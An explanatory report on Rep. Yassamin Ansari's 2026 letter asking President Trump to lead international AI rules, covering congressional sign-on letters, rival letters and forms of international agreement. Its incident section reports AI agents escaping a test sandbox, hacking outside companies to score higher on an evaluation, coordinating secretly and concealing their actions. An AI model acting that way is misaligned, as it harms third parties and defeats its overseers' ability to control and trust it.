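# Rep. Yassamin Ansari's September 2026 letter asking President Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules

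## The letter, its author and why it came in September 2026

In a letter to President Donald Trump, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who represents Arizona's third congressional district, asks his administration to lead other countries in setting rules for artificial intelligence. The letter was circulating among House Democrats in mid-September 2026, after a summer in which AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, had broken into other organisations' computers. The weekend before the letter became public, the heads of both companies said AI development needed to slow down. On 22 September, eight days after the first report of the letter, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected international control of AI.

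### What the letter asks for

Nearly everything known about the letter comes from one news item. Early on Monday 14 September, the news site Semafor published *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026), which reported that House Democrats were circulating the letter. Gold worked from a copy shared with Semafor. In the sentence she quotes, the signers "strongly urge" Trump's officials to "lead a coordinated international effort". They want that effort to "establish a global framework", which would "guide the development of" AI.

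Ansari is asking the president and the departments under him, which conduct American diplomacy, to act, rather than asking Congress to pass a law. She asks that the United States "lead", which means calling other governments together and putting proposals to them, and goes further than joining work already under way elsewhere. In a "coordinated" effort, governments agree on rules together instead of each writing its own. The quoted sentence names no countries, so it could describe an arrangement among American allies, a bargain with China, or something open to every state.

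"Global framework" is the vaguest and most important phrase in the sentence. A framework can be a treaty with duties and inspections, a set of shared technical standards, or a page of principles that ministers sign at a summit. It is unclear from the sentence which of these Ansari wanted, or whether the result would be binding.

The word "development" is more definite. Developing an AI system means building, training and testing it before anyone uses it. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before finishing it is a rule about development, while a ban on faking an official's voice with AI is a rule about use. Ansari's sentence is about development, which happens inside a small number of companies. She uses the verb "guide" and doesn't call for a pause or a slowdown in that sentence, although many people were calling for one that weekend. Semafor used stronger language to describe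 the letter, saying she was "imploring" Trump to set "rules".

No full text of the letter has surfaced, nor has a press release from Ansari's office, a list of signers, a sending date or a comment from the White House. It is unclear whether the letter ever went to the president. It is also unclear how many members agreed with it, since Gold's phrase "House Democrats" shows only that members were passing it around.

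### Yassamin Ansari

Ansari came to politics from climate diplomacy. After earning a degree in international relations at Stanford, she joined the team that advised UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon on the 2015 Paris climate agreement, according to The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site. Grist, an environmental magazine, reports that she spent a year in that job. She worked on a climate summit in Washington in 2016 and on another in San Francisco for California Governor Jerry Brown. In 2019 she returned to the UN as a climate adviser to Secretary-General António Guterres and brought more than 1,000 young people from over 140 countries to the first UN Youth Climate Summit. Those last details come from PAAIA, an Iranian American advocacy group whose political action committee supported her first campaign, but Grist also credits her with coordinating the youth summit. Phoenix voters elected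 her to the city council in 2021, when she was 28, and she later served as vice mayor.

Ansari is a former UN climate adviser, so she may well see a worldwide agreement convened by governments as the natural answer to a worldwide risk. This is a guess from her biography, and the known wording of the letter does not mention climate or Paris.

Her earlier work on AI in Congress was domestic and much narrower. In the summer of 2025 she introduced the AI Impersonation Prevention Act, a bill against using AI-generated content to impersonate federal officials with intent to mislead. It covers the president and vice president, the cabinet, White House officials and members of both chambers of Congress, and it allows parody, satire and other expressive work that carries a clear disclaimer. She introduced it because an impostor had used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and had tried to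 contact senior US security personnel. *Rep. Ansari Introduces AI Impersonation Prevention Act to Safeguard National Security* (Office of Rep. Yassamin Ansari, 2025) lists five cosponsors and quotes her as saying that "we must act now to establish stringent guardrails and accountability". The bill applies to people who misuse AI and places no duty on the companies that build it.

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Ansari raised the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran, the technology's energy use and its possible effects on the climate, according to a news account on one participant's website (Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be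 "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI was going to kill anyone in the room or outside it, though he wanted the government to fund serious safety research.

On 10 August, Ansari was one of nineteen members who signed a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson demanding open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). The signatories began with test models that had hacked outside organisations, described these cases as a possible "canary in the coal mine", and then warned of mass unemployment. Ansari's signature on a colleague's letter is weaker evidence of her thinking than a text of her own, but it is the best documented link between her and the events of that summer. It predates the report of her own letter by five weeks.

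### The incidents of the summer

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as companies release better ones. An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment to work through a task without a person approving each step.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a locked environment where the company was testing their skill at cybersecurity. They reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. No human attacker had told them to. They were trying to score higher on the evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said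 it had forced the company to pause its own model training. On a podcast he added, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that the agents had coordinated the attack through a secret messaging board. On 26 August the company published a 37-page technical post-mortem, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, the fullest independent account of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, when many of the key steps took place.

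Casar and colleagues also describe three occasions when Anthropic's models left a testing environment and hacked another entity, and they fault the company for failing to notice for months.

Many in the field saw these cases as more than ordinary hacking, though outsiders might not have. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, offers an explanation in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. In his reading, OpenAI had in effect lost control of its technology: the agents organised themselves, broke containment to cheat at their task and concealed what they were doing. Researchers had discussed each of those behaviours for years as something a capable system might one day do. Martin says alarm also came from Anthropic's report that users in unnamed countries had tried to get help from the company's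 model Claude with research that could aid in building biological weapons.

On 16 September, two days after the Semafor report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate to argue for binding federal standards, citing the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Americans for Responsible Innovation posted the letter (ARI, 2026).

### Self-improving AI and the warnings of early September

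The whistleblowers were worried about something larger than hacking, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the work that makes the next AI systems more capable. A company uses its current model for part of the research behind the next one. The new model is better at research, so it does more of the work and does it faster, and the model after that arrives sooner. People use the term both for this loop while humans still direct it and for the point at which they no longer need to. Martin means the second when he speaks of systems that can independently improve and replace themselves. The danger he sees is that if models are more capable than the people who design and train them, those people can no longer impose their will on them.

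By early June, Anthropic had said publicly that it wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, as *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers included senior executives and described the statement's aim as building the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

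The wording of that statement is close to Ansari's. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the statement's central request, that the American government "support an international effort" to create technical means and forms of governance for pacing automated AI development. Ansari also asked for an "international effort", but she wanted the government to lead it, and her framework would cover AI development in general. It is unknown whether her office borrowed from the statement, and the shared phrase proves little because it is common in diplomatic English.

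On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no AI laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling up at full speed over the long term. (*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.) On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training frontier models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with the fate of humanity. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic前研究员离职警告* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives these dates and reports that his post drew more than 160 million views within days.

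Coxon claimed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, echoed the claim, and Huxiu reports that he put the chance of human extinction from AI over the next ten years at more than 10%. OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, was less sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that, hours before Coxon's announcement, Clark posted that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast" and did not know the answer. The day after Coxon's resignation, The News International's *Why AI's own builders are suddenly begging you to slow down* (2026) described a wave of public warnings from staff at both companies.

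On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to immediately slow the pace at which they improve their models. His most specific fear, which grew out of the Hugging Face incident, was that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees and asked other companies to do the same. He also wanted democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day, and that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right".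 According to Martin, Google's AI leadership had joined them within twenty-four hours of the essay. The next day, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reported Amodei's remark that he expected AI systems' capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year.

These warnings were forecasts by people with money at stake. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. But those giving the warnings also had financial reasons not to. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, AI stocks fell after the weekend, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay his company's offering. An executive who wanted only to raise his share price would be unlikely to call his product dangerous that week, though he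 might if he expected regulation to hurt his rivals more.

The companies' agreement did not mean that any of them would slow down. Martin describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each would accept a slower pace if the others did too, but a company that slowed alone would fall behind its competitors, so each has reason to carry on even when all of them would prefer to stop racing. The US government could change that for American companies by holding them all to the same limit, but the same problem would remain between countries. A request like Ansari's addresses this by asking the president to arrange a shared limit among governments.

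Even Anthropic's own proposals differed on which governments to work with. On the day Amodei called for eventual coordination with authoritarian states, the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called on Washington to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China." She also called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and allow the government to block unsafe ones. A government can bargain with a rival while denying it equipment, but the two policies are in tension.

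The dates make it doubtful that Ansari's letter was a response to Amodei's essay. The Semafor report came less than two days after the essay, over a weekend, and House Democrats already had the letter by then. Her office could have drafted a short letter in that time, but the July incidents and the employees' statement had been public for weeks and fit the timing better. The quoted sentence gives no reasons, so any account of her motives rests on the timing and on what she had signed in August.

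### Congress and the diplomatic calendar

Congress seemed unlikely to pass the AI rules Ansari wanted soon. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, published on the day of the Semafor report. Two days later, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development than before but had no quick path to a law. Casar and colleagues had been harsher in August, writing that Congress had "completely failed to respond". Ansari also belonged to the minority party in the House, which does not control what comes to the floor.

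Much of the domestic argument was about two other documents called "frameworks", both unrelated to the global framework in her letter. One was the national AI framework that the Trump administration released on 20 March 2026. In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Speaker Johnson and four other Republican leaders committed the House to act on it and spoke of the need to "beat China in the global AI race". The other was a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, which supported an executive order of 2 June. The White House kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. Senators had told the administration in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a proper process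 for evaluating frontier models needed a basis in statute. Democrats were still pressing for the text nearly a month after the advocates' request, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

Ansari was therefore asking for leadership on international rules from an administration that described AI as a race and had not yet made its voluntary domestic rules public.

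The diplomatic calendar was a better reason to write to the president just then. The UN General Assembly was about to hear from heads of state, and Trump was about to meet President Xi Jinping of China, which has the strongest AI industry outside the United States. Within ten days of the Semafor report, Trump would have a chance to raise AI rules with almost every government, and then with China, whose agreement mattered most. Other members of Congress saw the same opportunity. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) appeared on 18 September, and the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) released its own letter on 24 September, as the two presidents met.

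The industry's warnings continued after both occasions. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that on 28 September a group of AI pioneers and executives said the world was unprepared for an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid burst of recursive self-improvement.

### Timeline, June to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The White House issues an executive order, supported by a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that it does not publish. |
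| 5 June | *Scientific American* reports Anthropic's call for AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. |
| 7–13 July | Many of the key events behind the Hugging Face breach take place at OpenAI. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and hacked outside companies. |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier". |
| 10 August | Ansari and eighteen other members of the House ask for hearings with AI chief executives. |
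| 26 August | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood Research, publish reports on the breach. |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra. |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist warns that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring. |
| 9 September | Jacob Coxon announces his departure from Anthropic with a public warning. |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Altman and Musk agree. |
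| 14 September | Semafor reports that the Ansari letter is circulating among House Democrats. |
| 22 September | Trump tells the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects international control of AI. |
| 24 September | Trump meets Xi. |
| 28 September | AI pioneers and executives warn of an "intelligence explosion". |
| 6 October | Semafor reports that Democrats are still pressing the White House to release its voluntary framework. |
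| Early December | The Ansari letter still has no known full text, list of signers, sending date or White House reply. |

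## How a letter from members of Congress works, and what others asked for that month

Ansari was still collecting signatures for her letter when Semafor reported on it. It was a *sign-on letter*, which one member of Congress drafts and circulates for colleagues to sign before it is sent. Such a letter has no legal force, even if every member of the House signs it. Members write them because they take little effort and the majority party cannot stop them. In the ten weeks after the Semafor report, at least five other groups of members made their own requests about AI, and most were more specific than hers.

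### From draft to reply

Staff in the member's office usually write the draft. They have to decide early whom to address, because that determines what the signers can sensibly ask for. Only the president can commit the United States to leading an international effort, but a cabinet secretary is more directly involved in preparing for a particular meeting.

The member then looks for signers, usually through a "Dear Colleague" letter, named after its greeting. *“Dear Colleague” Letters*, from the Congressional Research Service, defines this as official correspondence that a member, committee or officer of either chamber distributes widely to other congressional offices. The sender can write to everyone in the chamber, to the other chamber, or to a smaller group such as all Democrats. To gather signatures, the sender distributes both an invitation to colleagues and the letter they are to sign.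 Gold quoted from the letter to be signed. She wrote that House Democrats were circulating it, which fits an invitation sent to one party, though Ansari may have asked some Republicans too.

In *“Dear Colleague” Letters in the House of Representatives*, the Congressional Research Service traces the practice of sending these letters to at least the 1800s and the name to 1913 or earlier. The House distributed them through an email system from 2003 to 2008 and has used a web-based one since. Sending one now takes very little effort, and members send a lot of them. The number had grown enough that the Congressional Research Service (2011), in a study of how members used the system, raised the question of how to help offices manage the letters they received. An invitation to sign something about AI therefore competes with many others.

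Outside groups often help find signers. On 29 April 2026 the American Iron and Steel Institute, a trade association, sent House members and their trade staff a memo, AISI's *Sign Reps. Mike Kelly and Bilirakis's Letter to Secretaries Bessent and Lutnick* (2026). The association wanted signatures on the letter, which was about Chinese vehicles, before an earlier summit between Trump and Xi. The memo opens with the industry's case against subsidised Chinese steel, so aides had the argument and the request in one document. It is unknown whether any group did the same for Ansari.

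An invitation normally gives a closing date and names an aide to contact. Offices can extend the date if signatures come in slowly. Nobody has reported Ansari's closing date. If she wanted the letter to reach Trump before he spoke at the United Nations on 22 September, her colleagues had about a week left to sign when Gold's story appeared.

Sometimes a reporter gets a copy while members are still signing. The author's office may supply it in the hope that publicity will bring in more names, but any office that received it could pass it on. Gold does not name her source. A story at this stage gives the author some attention even if few colleagues end up signing. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland's letter to Trump got publicity later in the process. Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek report of an exclusive by the American news site Politico, covered it on the day he and his colleagues sent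 it, when it had 17 signers.

After signing closes, the author's office sends the letter to the addressee. It usually publishes the text and a press release at the same time. Other signers may put out releases under their own names, which can make it hard to tell who led the letter. The Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee announced Van Hollen's letter under the headline *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, although Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington had only joined it.

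Publicity is a large part of the purpose of such a letter, so the lack of any release from Ansari's office makes it less likely that she sent hers. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), an Indian news agency's report of 24 September, describes other Democratic appeals to Trump on AI from the preceding days but does not mention hers, which is slight further evidence that she did not send it. She may still have sent it, since an office can send a letter without announcing it and a news agency may not report every letter.

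Members drop letters for ordinary reasons, such as too few signatures, events that make the request outdated, or another member's letter on the same subject. Four days after Gold's story, Ansari signed a letter on AI diplomacy with China that senior Democrats on the Foreign Affairs Committee had organised. She might have dropped her own letter in favour of theirs, but nobody involved has said so, and members often sign several letters on one subject.

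Finally, the recipient may send a detailed answer or a polite acknowledgement, or may not reply. If there is no reply, members can write again or go to the press, as happened with the White House's confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. In October Gold described the latest Democratic request for the framework as part of "a sustained push for answers".

### Why a president need not act or answer

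A letter from members of Congress is not legally binding, so Trump could ignore the Ansari letter, or agree with it and do nothing, without breaking any law. Congress can bind a president by passing a law, which requires both chambers to pass the same bill and either the president to sign it or two thirds of each chamber to override his veto. The president also has more freedom in diplomacy than in most domestic matters, because he and his officials negotiate with other governments and members of Congress cannot do it for him.

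The Justice Department has addressed part of the question of whether Trump has to answer. In 2017 Curtis Gannon was acting head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the rest of the executive branch normally follows. In *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight*, a letter to the president's counsel dated 1 May 2017, he argued that the power to investigate the executive branch belongs to each chamber as a whole, which can delegate it to committees, subcommittees and their chairs. He wrote that other members, including a committee's most senior minority member, may ask for information, and that the executive branch may respond "at its discretion". The department added that these members cannot enforce their requests with a subpoena or contempt proceedings.

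Howard Gillman, Mark Graber and Keith Whittington, who reprint Gannon's opinion in material for a textbook, trace the question to early 2017. Democrats were in the minority and had few formal ways to investigate the new administration, so individual members began sending it requests for information. The department elaborated on its position in 2019, according to the law article *Minority Party Need Not Inquire*.

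Both opinions concern requests for information. A group of senators made such a request in early August 2026, asking how the administration decides that a frontier model is a national security risk. The administration had just lifted export controls on one developer's models, and OpenAI had limited access to its new model GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. According to Sen. Warner's office (2026), the senators ended with a list of points for the administration to clarify. They said the administration owed them an answer because Congress had delegated the power over exports, so the executive should keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it used that power (Office of Senator Schiff). In the Justice Department's view, officials could still decline to answer.

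In the sentence Gold quotes, Ansari asked for diplomacy, not documents, so Trump would be free to ignore her even without the opinions. The opinions would matter if she wrote again to ask what he had done, because in the department's view he would not have to tell her.

Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, fought the 2017 opinion with some success. He wrote to Steven Engel, Trump's nominee to run the Office of Legal Counsel, with questions about it. In *Nomination Objection*, Grassley (2017) then told the Senate he would object to any unanimous consent request on the nomination until Engel answered. The Senate relies on unanimous consent to move nominations quickly, so one senator's objection can cause a long delay. According to an essay published by the American Constitution Society (2026), a progressive legal group, Grassley forced the White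 House to abandon the opinion.

The Justice Department returned to the same position in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the word "abandon." The White House may have agreed to answer members' letters as a matter of policy while its lawyers kept saying it had no duty to. Either way, Grassley had something the administration wanted. House members do not vote on nominations, so Ansari could not have done what he did.

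### What a House majority can do

The party with the most seats in the House chooses the Speaker and the committee chairs, and so decides which hearings take place and which bills come to a vote. Democrats lacked these powers when Delia Ramirez and Greg Casar led the August letter asking for hearings with AI chief executives. Ramirez was the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for cybersecurity, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Rep. Casar's office, 2026), but she still had to ask the Republican Speaker to schedule the hearings.

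A chair who wanted those hearings could call them and, under House rules, could usually subpoena a witness who refused to come. Subpoenas are likely to work better on companies than on a president, because a company has no constitutional claim to keep its safety records from Congress. A White House can assert executive privilege over its diplomatic discussions and take the dispute to court for months or years.

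The majority can also pass bills. The minority has one way around the leadership, the *discharge petition*, which brings a bill out of committee and onto the floor if 218 members sign it. In a House with a Republican majority, a Democratic petition would need some Republican signers. A sign-on letter also collects members' signatures, but it does not force anyone to act, even if 218 members sign it.

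Congress has more direct control over the executive through spending, because the executive can spend only what a law provides. Congress can also attach conditions to that money. Since 2011, for example, spending laws have restricted NASA's use of federal money for bilateral cooperation with the Chinese government. Congress could in principle require reports on AI talks before a department received part of its budget, or fund an office to conduct the talks. But the House cannot impose such conditions alone, because a spending law must also pass the Senate and get past any presidential veto. It is also much easier for Congress to stop officials from holding talks than to make a president pursue them seriously.

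Voters chose a new House in the November 2026 midterm elections, but the old House, with its Republican majority, keeps its powers until the new one takes office in January 2027. If Democrats control the new House, members who signed the September letters could call the hearings they had been asking for and bring AI bills to the floor. If Republicans control it, those members will still depend on Republican chairs. A Democratic House could make it politically damaging for Trump to ignore requests for international rules, and could question his officials about them under oath, but it could not make him lead an international effort.

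### Evidence on whether letters work

The 2011 Congressional Research Service study covers how many "Dear Colleague" letters House members sent and what they used them for, both of which can be counted from the distribution system. Measuring whether letters to the executive change anything is much harder, because it requires comparing many similar decisions with and without a letter from a legislator.

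At a department that rules on thousands of grant applications, a researcher could compare the approval rate for applications that a member of Congress wrote about with the rate for the rest. This comparison could mislead, because if members write mostly on behalf of strong applicants, those applicants will do better whether or not an official reads the letter. It would be better to follow similar applications over time, or to look for cases where a member stopped writing for reasons unrelated to the applications, such as losing a seat.

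A study like that would be weak evidence about the effect of the Ansari letter. A grant officer makes routine decisions under fixed criteria and may want to please a legislator when doing so takes little effort. A president deciding whether to seek international rules on AI is making a single, major political decision while advisers, companies and foreign governments try to influence him. There is also no comparison group of similar presidents who did not get a letter.

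The letter that Ansari signed on 18 September shows how hard it is to tell whether a letter influenced policy. The signers asked the administration, among other things, to set up a standing crisis channel with China. Within days Trump and Xi had agreed to create an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. But officials may well have had the idea before any of these members wrote, since Van Hollen and his colleagues began their own letter by citing public reports that the administration already planned to discuss AI with China. A memo or an official's account that connected the channel to the letter would be much better evidence than the order of events.

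Letters may matter more for their effect on people other than the recipient. Colleagues can see from the signatures who might cosponsor a bill, and voters and reporters can later hold members to the position they signed. That may make the effort worthwhile for a member of the minority, even if she expects nothing from the president.

### The other letters of September

The first request came two days after the Semafor report. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists ten signers, seven Democrats and three Republicans, led by Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Don Beyer of Virginia. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and asked House leaders to advance legislation urgently. They wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills that the House could vote on.

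Trahan and one of the Republican signers, Jay Obernolte of California, had introduced a more ambitious bill in July. Their FRONTIER Act would create the first federal safety rules for the most powerful AI systems. It would require companies to disclose risks, undergo independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government. Incident reporting and outside testing also appear in proposals for international rules, so a law like this would give an American negotiator an example to show other governments.

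On 18 September Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led a letter with his colleagues Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. Twenty-six other Democrats signed, including Ansari. They wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, six days before Xi's meeting with Trump, and asked for a sustained dialogue with China on AI safety. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats list four aims:

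- shared standards and red lines for AI safety, a red line being something both governments agree must not happen;
- a standing channel for communicating in an AI emergency and for reporting unusual events;
- measures against the spread of advanced AI capabilities to third parties;
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety.

The signers supported talking to a rival because, they wrote, the two countries with the most capable AI systems had "no reliable means to inform one another of or jointly address risks". They wanted to reduce the chance of miscalculation and to deal with dangers that neither country could manage alone. Their request is narrower than a call for a global framework, and it is the most detailed statement about international AI policy that carries Ansari's name.

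Van Hollen's letter followed on 23 September, the day after Trump rejected international control of AI at the United Nations. He and sixteen other Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth, asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS. They compared the task to nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to check compliance despite their hostility. They also wanted people to keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons and other military AI.

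Enikos and the Senate Commerce Committee give different impressions of how far the senators went. Enikos put the possible pause in its headline. The committee's release quotes three passages from the letter, on standards, monitoring, human control and verification, and none of them mentions a pause. Both accounts are fair in what they include, but someone who read only the release would think the letter was more cautious.

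The next day, as Trump and Xi met, the Problem Solvers Caucus announced a letter from its AI working group and its two chairs, the Democrat Tom Suozzi and the Republican Brian Fitzpatrick. Its central request, the closest of any to Ansari's, was for the administration to lead international efforts to set clear standards for the safe and secure development of advanced AI. The group also asked for coordination with China on testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for using AI in cyberattacks on critical American infrastructure. The caucus did not say in its announcement how many members signed.

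| Date (2026) | Addressee | Signers | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September (reported; no known sending date) | President Trump | Ansari; other signers unknown | Lead an international effort to establish a global framework for AI development |
| 16 September | House leaders | Trahan, Beyer and 8 others (7 Democrats, 3 Republicans) | Advance AI legislation urgently |
| 18 September | Secretaries Rubio and Bessent | Meeks, Bera, Jacobs and 26 others (all Democrats) | Open a dialogue with China with four stated aims |
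| 23 September | President Trump | Van Hollen and 16 others (all Democrats) | Negotiate a formal agreement with China, with verification; consider a mutual pause |
| 24 September | President Trump | Suozzi (Democrat), Fitzpatrick (Republican) and the caucus's AI working group | Lead on international standards; coordinate with China on testing and incident reporting |

The letters shared several signers. Five of the seven Democrats on the Trahan letter also signed the Meeks letter, and Fitzpatrick signed both the Trahan letter and his own caucus's. Republicans joined the two efforts that asked for domestic legislation or American leadership. Only Democrats signed the two letters about talks with China, but with so few letters this could reflect who was invited to sign.

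Some of the same Democrats also wanted to be tougher on China. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer pressed Trump that week to limit Chinese access to advanced American chips and the equipment for making them. A photograph in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) shows Warren, who had signed Van Hollen's letter, with Schumer at a news conference on the Xi meeting on 23 September. Anthropic's proposals contain the same tension, and a negotiator would have to decide whether chip controls were open to discussion.

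Timing also limited what the later letters could do, because officials settle much of a summit's agenda before the leaders meet. The Meeks group wrote six days ahead to two cabinet secretaries, who could still raise the subject with their staff. Van Hollen's group wrote one day ahead, and the caucus wrote while the meeting was under way. Those last two letters probably had more value as public statements than as advice for the meeting.

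### Requests that someone could check

The sentence that Gold quotes leaves the kind of framework open and sets no date. If the White House had replied to Ansari's letter that it was already leading the world on AI, she would have had trouble using that sentence to prove it wrong. The administration could have pointed to American companies' dominance, a speech or a meeting with allies, and said that it had done what she asked.

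The crisis channel in the Meeks letter is much easier to check. One could ask whether the two governments have named the officials who will use it, whether a test message gets through, and, after an incident, whether anyone used it. Contact between researchers is also easy to verify, though a single workshop might satisfy the wording. Outsiders could not judge "shared standards and red lines" without a published text. Stopping the spread of advanced AI to third parties is closer to a continuing policy than a step that someone can complete.

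Van Hollen's group of senators made a more demanding request, for both a formal agreement and technical means of checking that both sides were keeping it. Without such checks, two governments could sign an agreement on safety testing within a week but have no way to tell whether a laboratory in the other country had skipped the tests.

A general request can win support from members who disagree about a pause or chip exports but agree on American leadership, and it lets a president accept the idea and choose his own method. It also leaves room for countries other than China. With a specific request, officials might carry out only the easiest item, such as opening a channel that nobody uses, and treat the matter as closed. A practical middle course for Ansari's letter would have been to keep the broad aim and add a first step with a date, such as inviting a named group of governments to a meeting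 before the end of the year. She may have done this in parts of the letter that are not public.

### The Republican appeal in November

On 20 November two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support low-cost American AI models that could compete with Chinese ones, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They were Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China. Their request fits the administration's view of AI as a race. They were concerned about *open-weight* models, whose core components anyone can download, modify and run. Chinese companies lead in these models. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, were all Chinese.

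The two chairs asked the administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources, and asked Trump to direct government agencies to use the resulting products. Neither request requires a foreign government's agreement, and both would leave a record in contracts and computing allocations, so they were easier to carry out and check than anything requested in the September letters.

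Garbarino and Moolenaar made their appeal hours after Trump returned from another meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, where he had spoken warmly of China. They warned instead that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. Because their party controlled the House, they had powers that Ansari lacked, such as calling officials to a hearing on the subject, but their appeal on policy was also only a request.

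## How a president could lead other countries to agree on AI rules

Trump could have begun the effort Ansari's letter asks for without waiting for Congress. The Supreme Court has said that the president alone negotiates with other governments, so he can invite them to talks on AI at any time. Whether he needs Congress later depends on the kind of agreement he wants. He can agree to a joint statement on his own authority, but a treaty can need the votes of 67 senators.

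### The four forms of agreement

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the forms that an American commitment to other countries can take.

| Form | Who must consent | Likely speed | Binding? | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Months to decades | Yes | Alone, in modern practice |
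| Executive agreement approved by Congress | Both chambers, by passing a law before or after the talks | As fast as a bill can pass | Yes | Probably alone, unless the law restricts it |
| Executive agreement on the president's authority alone | The president | As fast as the other side agrees | Yes | Alone |
| Political commitment | The president | As fast as the other side agrees | No | Alone, at any time |

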